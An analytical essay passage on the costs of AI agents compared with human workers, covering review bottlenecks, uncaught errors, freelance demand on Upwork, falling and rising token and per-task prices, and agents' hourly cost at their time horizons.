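An expert who takes 404 minutes to do a GDPval task could check between three and four finished ones in that time. A company that has agents do all the writing can therefore increase output only about fourfold before it runs out of experts to check the work. Software companies already have a version of this problem because programmers normally review each other's changes before merging them into the product.

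*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged. The company gave its developers unlimited use of commercial coding tools, so it was an unusually good place for AI to succeed. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. It compares each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, and adjusts for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months.

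Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. In the tenth month, the company's output per person was close to double its earlier level. The additional pull requests were larger and included more new features and bug fixes, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

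The number of pull requests per reviewer also roughly doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers were covering more pull requests than people were, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting. The company had kept *r* down by checking less carefully and handing much of the checking to software.

The lighter review may have been sensible, because the share of changes that developers later had to undo or fix stayed flat. But there were twice as many changes, so the number of faulty ones also doubled. Developers also fix only the faults they notice, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

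AI-written code can also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with code written by people. It also cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review.

A law firm that had agents write twice as many contracts wouldn't even have automated tests to catch some of the mistakes. Its partners would have to read all the contracts, hire more lawyers to read them, or send some out unread.

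### Errors that nobody catches

If bad work gets past the check, the client pays for the damage as well. Let *q* be the chance that this happens on a given task and *D* the average damage. Trying the agent first then pays only when

$$c+r+qD<pH.$$

Here *p* is the chance that the checker accepts the work, rightly or wrongly. A careless checker makes the agent look cheaper than it is, because carelessness raises *p* and lowers *r*, while *qD* doesn't appear on any invoice.

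For example, the AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on RLI approved 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 deliverables, which at average prices seems to justify spending $113 per attempt. But at least 28 of those 43 were bad. If a freelancer had to redo the work for every disappointed client, that would cost $74 per attempt and leave $39, about what the human evaluators' acceptance rate justified. Any client who went elsewhere would be a further loss.

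Rare catastrophic failures can matter more than ordinary ones. In the GDPval analysis, experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic, a category for things like insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. That is about 1.8% of all tasks. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten of these failures, one still gets through in about every 550 tasks. GPT-5 saved $54 per task with one attempt and a check, so the saving would disappear if each uncaught failure cost $30,000 on average. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out these costs.

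People make disastrous mistakes too, so the cost comparison should count only the difference between their mistakes and the agent's. Nobody seems to have measured that difference on the same tasks, though it could easily determine whether an agent is cheaper than a person in medicine, law or tax.

When mistakes are cheap, it can be better not to check for them at all. Suppose an agent writes product descriptions for an online shop, one in ten is misleading, and each misleading one costs the shop $20 in returned goods. The errors cost an average of $2 per description, while having an employee spend five minutes checking each one, at $50 an hour, would cost about $4. An agent can be very cheap for this work but too expensive for a firm's tax return at the same error rate, because mistakes on a tax return can cost much more.

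### Have clients switched?

If agents were already cheaper for some jobs, clients should be hiring fewer people to do them. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study of the freelance platform Upwork carried out with the company and published on 10 November 2026, finds that demand is shifting as AI use grows, that clients ask for AI in more kinds of work, and that AI-related projects are larger.

*Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (MakhanaMornings, 2026) compares AI-related freelance job posts with other posts in the same line of work and the same month, using data up to April 2026. Fixed budgets were about 52% higher for the AI-related posts, but the hourly rates clients offered were only 1.5% higher. AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days than other hourly contracts. Clients were apparently buying more work per project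 rather than paying much more per hour.

These are associations, so they don't show that AI made any project bigger. They also don't show how many clients have stopped hiring. A shop owner who has ChatGPT write her product descriptions never posts the job, so she doesn't appear in a comparison of posted jobs. The total could fall even as AI-related projects grow.

Both organisations also benefit from the finding that AI brings freelancers bigger projects. OpenAI sells the AI and has an interest in showing that it doesn't put people out of work, while Upwork needs clients to keep hiring freelancers. The two companies also jointly offer AI training certificates (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026, *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*). The figures may still be right, but independent evidence is more useful here.

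Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. The freelancer's hourly rate became a better predictor of who got the job, while education, work history and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful as predictors. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers. One would expect this if clients thought a cheap freelancer with AI could do what used to take an expensive one.

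The decline looks steeper at the bottom of the market. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's managers told investors early in 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. It also cites the data firm Vollna, which counted more than 2.2 million Upwork posts from 2025. Posts fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level posts fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. A fall that broad probably has causes besides AI, such as the state of the economy or clients moving to other platforms.

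Small jobs are going first, even though a low *H* leaves little room for failed attempts, partly because they are often quick to check. A client can read a 200-word product description in a minute. Finding a freelancer may take the client an hour whether the job is worth $50 or $5,000, and that hour is a large part of the cost of a small job. Agents are also good at much of this work. Mazeika and colleagues left content writing out of RLI partly because AI could already do many of the projects, so the 15.8% acceptance rate is weak evidence about the categories that seem to have lost the most posts.

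Other clients still need people after an agent has failed. Edgecliffe-Johnson reports that some clients' agents have posted jobs on Upwork to hire people for work the agents couldn't do, though the agents haven't had much success so far.

Freelancers use AI too, so the human price in the formula isn't fixed. Upwork (2026) reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, so total earnings from this work rose by about 65%. Some of the fall per contract may come from smaller jobs. But if freelancers pass on what they save by using AI, an agent working alone has to beat a lower price. A 13% cut in RLI's prices would lower Fable 5's break-even from $100 to $87. A client who hires a freelancer also gets someone who checks the AI's work before delivering it and can be asked to fix it.

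## Are agents getting cheaper or dearer as they take on longer work?

The price of a run matters more now that agents work for longer. People disagree about whether these longer runs are getting cheaper, partly because "the cost of AI" can mean three different prices.

The *token price* is what a developer charges for processing a given amount of text. The *price of fixed performance* is the least a buyer can pay for work of a set standard, such as a certain score on a test. The *price of the best performance* is what it costs to run the strongest agent available at the time. With invented numbers, they could move like this:

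| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a million tokens | $10 | $4 |
| Tokens needed to reconcile one bank account | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Price of that reconciliation | $2.00 | $0.40 |
| Tokens the best agent uses on the hardest job it can do | 1 million | 10 million |
| Price of that job | $10 | $40 |

Tokens cost 60% less than last year and the reconciliation costs 80% less, but running the best agent on the hardest job it can do costs four times as much. That isn't necessarily bad for the employer, because the hardest job has changed. If last year's took a person two hours and this year's takes eight, the agent costs the same per hour of human work as before.

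### What happened to token prices

An agent's model processes the whole history again at each step, so most of the tokens in a run are cached input, which is billed at a lower price. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the cost of coding agents at Kimi K3's list prices. At low reasoning effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. An output token therefore cost about 50 times as much as a cached one. The same run would cost 3.4 times as much if the provider charged the full input price for cached text, so an agent's bill is hard to estimate from the headline token price alone.

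Developers seldom change the price of a model after releasing it. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 list prices and found that the price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly. Buyers got more for their money because each new model cost about as much as the weaker ones it replaced.

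To measure that gain, Zhu gave each model a capability score θ, estimated from its results on many benchmarks, and fitted this equation to the prices *p*:

$$\log p=\alpha+\beta\theta+\delta_t$$

The term δ tracks how the price of a constant level of capability changes from month to month. On Zhu's main estimate, this price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The estimated price didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

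The result also depends on which benchmarks go into the score. Six showed signs that newer models might have trained on the questions. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the gaps between their scores, which the equation uses. Across Zhu's treatments, the annual fall ranged from 29% to 59%.

Those rates are much lower than earlier ones. Epoch AI found that the token price at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and its estimates for particular tests and scores ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The two studies cover different years and also measure different prices. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that reached a given score, while Zhu averaged the prices of all models on sale. If a $1 model arrives that is as good as an existing $10 model, the lowest price falls by 90%, but the geometric mean of the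 two prices is only 68% below $10. The lowest price should matter more to an employer who can switch models freely.

### The same score for less, the best score for more

A lower price per token doesn't save money if the model needs far more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates what each model cost to run on a test by multiplying the tokens it used by the prices at the time, for April 2024 to November 2025. It then estimates how fast the cost of a given score fell, using only models that scored higher or cost less than earlier ones.

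| Test | Annual fall in the price of a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Of the three tests, bug fixing is the closest to an agent's work, but it has the weakest evidence, with only 13 data points and an estimate too uncertain to rule out a rise in prices. On the science questions, the price of reaching a high score fell much faster (31-fold a year) than the price of reaching a low one (1.7-fold).

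Over the same period, the cost of running the best model on these tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. That range is rough because only five to seven models set a record on each test, but higher spending clearly accounts for some of the progress in scores. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and bug fixing.

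More recently, Epoch AI put the fall in AI's price at 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, the estimate goes back to 2023 and takes the cheapest route to each level of performance, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu tried to calculate a price per completed task too, by multiplying each model's price by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The answer changed with the period and the estimation window:

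| Period | Estimated annual change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

All three intervals include zero, so these data can't show whether the price of a completed task rose or fell. The main problem is that Zhu had only one set of token counts, from summer 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result that appeared in an earlier version of the paper. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that define Epoch AI's lowest prices, so they don't contradict the 13-fold estimate.

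### An agent's hourly rate

None of these studies compares an agent's cost with the length of the job. In December 2025, Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, proposed doing so with an hourly cost:

$$\text{hourly cost}=\frac{\text{cost of running the agent on a task at its 50\% time horizon}}{\text{hours a person needs for that task}}$$

An agent that costs $20 to run on a task that would take a person two hours costs $10 per hour of human work, even if it finishes in five minutes. If the length of the tasks agents can do and the cost of running them both triple every year, this hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the task length, the newest agents become worse value compared with people, even though they can do longer tasks.

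METR's headline time horizons don't show whether agents are getting cheaper or more expensive, because METR is trying to measure the best an agent can do. It keeps spending at least until performance stops improving, and often well past that point. Ord instead used a METR chart of how each agent's horizon grows with the money spent per task. At first, the horizon grows faster than spending. Then returns diminish, and eventually the curve goes nearly flat. The hourly cost is lowest just before returns start to diminish, and after that it climbs steeply.

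| Agent | Hourly cost at lower spending | Hourly cost at higher spending |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |

A human software engineer on the same chart costs about $120 an hour, whatever the length of the task. GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, so a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much. GPT-5 also fails half of the tasks at its horizon, so each accepted result costs even more.

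Ord points out that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were only estimates, so the costs it reported for them could be several times too high. That wouldn't change the shape of the curves, and the finding that each agent costs more per hour near its limit seems solid. His further claim that agents with longer horizons cost more per hour depends on a weak correlation among a handful of models. He didn't plot hourly cost against release date, which would directly test whether newer agents are worse value.

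METR (2026) also found diminishing returns, on a single hard problem. The problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two regular contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR gave agents large budgets and looked for the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when checked again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but their horizons were at most $3,000. On a budget of $500, one of the newer agents might achieve more on this problem than a person would, but people would achieve more on a budget of $50,000.

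In most of METR's runs, tokens were a minor expense, and 70% to 90% of the money went on chips for the agents' experiments, partly because the harness used the chips wastefully. METR doubts that a more economical harness would change the expenditure horizons dramatically, because the agents eventually stopped finding improvements.

### How long does a high price last?

In another essay, Ord argued that reinforcement learning helps models mostly by letting them make use of longer outputs. A developer pays for training once, but long outputs cost money on every task, so he expected the cost burden to persist. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this. Harder tasks often need more steps, and the first users of a new ability may pay a lot for it. But every agent in Ord's chart was among the best when it came out, so the chart can't show what the same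 ability costs a year later.

The price of reaching a given level of performance can fall even when the price per token rises. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens were nearly three times as expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of a given level of performance generally falls 5-fold to 10-fold each year.

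Both sides can be right, since Ord describes the price of an ability when it first appears and Epoch AI describes what happens afterwards. If an agent can first do a job at *k* times a person's price, and the price of that ability falls by a factor *f* each year, it matches the person after

$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln f}\ \text{years}.$$

A job that starts at ten times the human price would match it in 11 months if the price fell 13-fold a year, or in 17 months if it fell 5-fold a year. If the price fell 40% a year, Zhu's main estimate for tokens, it would take four and a half years.

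Ord also expected practical use to fall further and further behind METR's trend. This would happen if each new generation of agents started out more expensive, relative to people, than the last. If that starting cost ratio, *k*, doubles every year while the price of any given ability falls to a fifth each year, the delay before agents can compete on price grows by about five months for every year of progress. The length of tasks that agents can do at a competitive price would still grow exponentially, but at about 70% of the rate of METR's trend.

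Epoch AI lists reasons why the fall in prices might slow. Much of the fall comes from *distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and there is probably a size below which a model can't be a good general agent. Distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A cheap model could therefore match last year's best model on a test but do worse on a law firm's untidy ledgers.

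### What OpenAI's researchers spend

Some of the heaviest users of agents work for the companies that make them. OpenAI's first figures (2026) cover its researchers' daily use of agents in mid-August, valued at the prices it charges outside customers. The later figures come from OpenAI's November update and TechRadar's account of it.

| | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
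| Mid-August 2026 | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

These figures measure spending, which can rise because each job costs more or because people hand over more jobs. Use certainly grew. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the daily working time of each researcher's agents rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days, and that by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. If the median researcher's agents also worked 5.7 eight-hour days per day, each agent cost about $53 per hour of running time. That isn't comparable with Ord's hourly cost, because an agent may do far more or far less in an hour than a person does.

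A bill of $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays much less because it runs its own models. An outside employer would pay closer to the list price, and few knowledge workers produce enough to justify that. OpenAI's researchers seem to value the agents highly. When they were asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In a separate question about computing power, the median was 30% of the team's supply, though both questions were hypothetical.

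### A better score at a twentieth of the cost?

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 suggests that the best performance needn't keep getting more expensive. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI claims that the new model scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost per task. OpenAI also claims that it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost.

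The comparison with Fable favours Astra in one respect, because OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum reasoning setting, where extra spending often adds little to the score, and Astra at "xhigh". A fairer comparison would show both models at several settings and compare their costs at the same score. Astra's result also covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. Those nine could move Fable's average by up to about seven points, enough to affect the lead in score, but they can hardly explain a twentyfold difference in cost.

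OpenAI cut token prices by 20% with GPT-6 Astra, which explains only a small part of the threefold saving. If the mix of cached, fresh and output tokens stayed the same, Astra must also have used fewer than half as many tokens per task. The saving was smaller on OpenAI's internal GDPval v2, where Astra produced 22% fewer output tokens than its predecessor. Together with the price cut, that makes the output about 38% cheaper.

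No outside organisation seems to have checked the cost figures. Epoch AI's test of Astra and Fable 5.2 that month measured quality, not cost. OpenAI's claim is plausible, because models with similar scores have differed widely in cost in independent tests, such as Mercor's month-end accounts. But a client would still have to pay for checking the work.

### How much of the cost does the architecture fix?

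The transformer does make the cost of a job grow faster than its length. For example, an agent might add 2,000 tokens to its history at each step, 500 of them its own output. Kimi K3's prices imply that a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh input token, and that an output token costs five times as much as a fresh input token. Over 20 steps, about 90% of the billed tokens would be cached, as in the coding runs. If the agent took 200 steps and kept its full history, the bill would be about 40 times as high for ten times as many steps, and most of it would be for rereading earlier text.

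A harness can limit that growth by replacing the history with a short summary every 20 steps, which brings the bill back to roughly ten times but risks losing details. Newer models also use forms of attention that need less memory and computation to keep and read each old token. The bill also depends on how much of the saving from its cache the provider passes on to customers.

The transformer architecture also adds to costs by requiring models to write out intermediate steps, but training largely determines how many steps a given job takes. For example, GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score with about an eighth as many tokens.

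Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the 5.3-fold annual fall in prices on the science questions combines roughly 1.4-fold from cheaper hardware, 1.15-fold from stronger competition and 3.2-fold from everything else, which they call algorithmic progress. The last factor includes better training data and distillation, but also changes to the network such as *mixture of experts*, in which only part of the model runs for each token. Their method can't measure how much each of these contributed. Some of the saving also came from shifting costs from use to training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that developers can cut the computation per use tenfold if they spend 10 to 100 times as much on training.

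The supply of chips could push prices up or down. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. It also warned in May that demand might still outrun supply and raise the price of the strongest models, especially for agents with long contexts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once if they all used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open models.

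The architecture therefore makes every extra step add to the cost, and with full attention it makes each step more expensive as the history grows. But it doesn't determine the number of steps or the price of a step. Both have changed severalfold within a year or two, while the leading models, as far as outsiders can tell, have remained transformers or close relatives of them.
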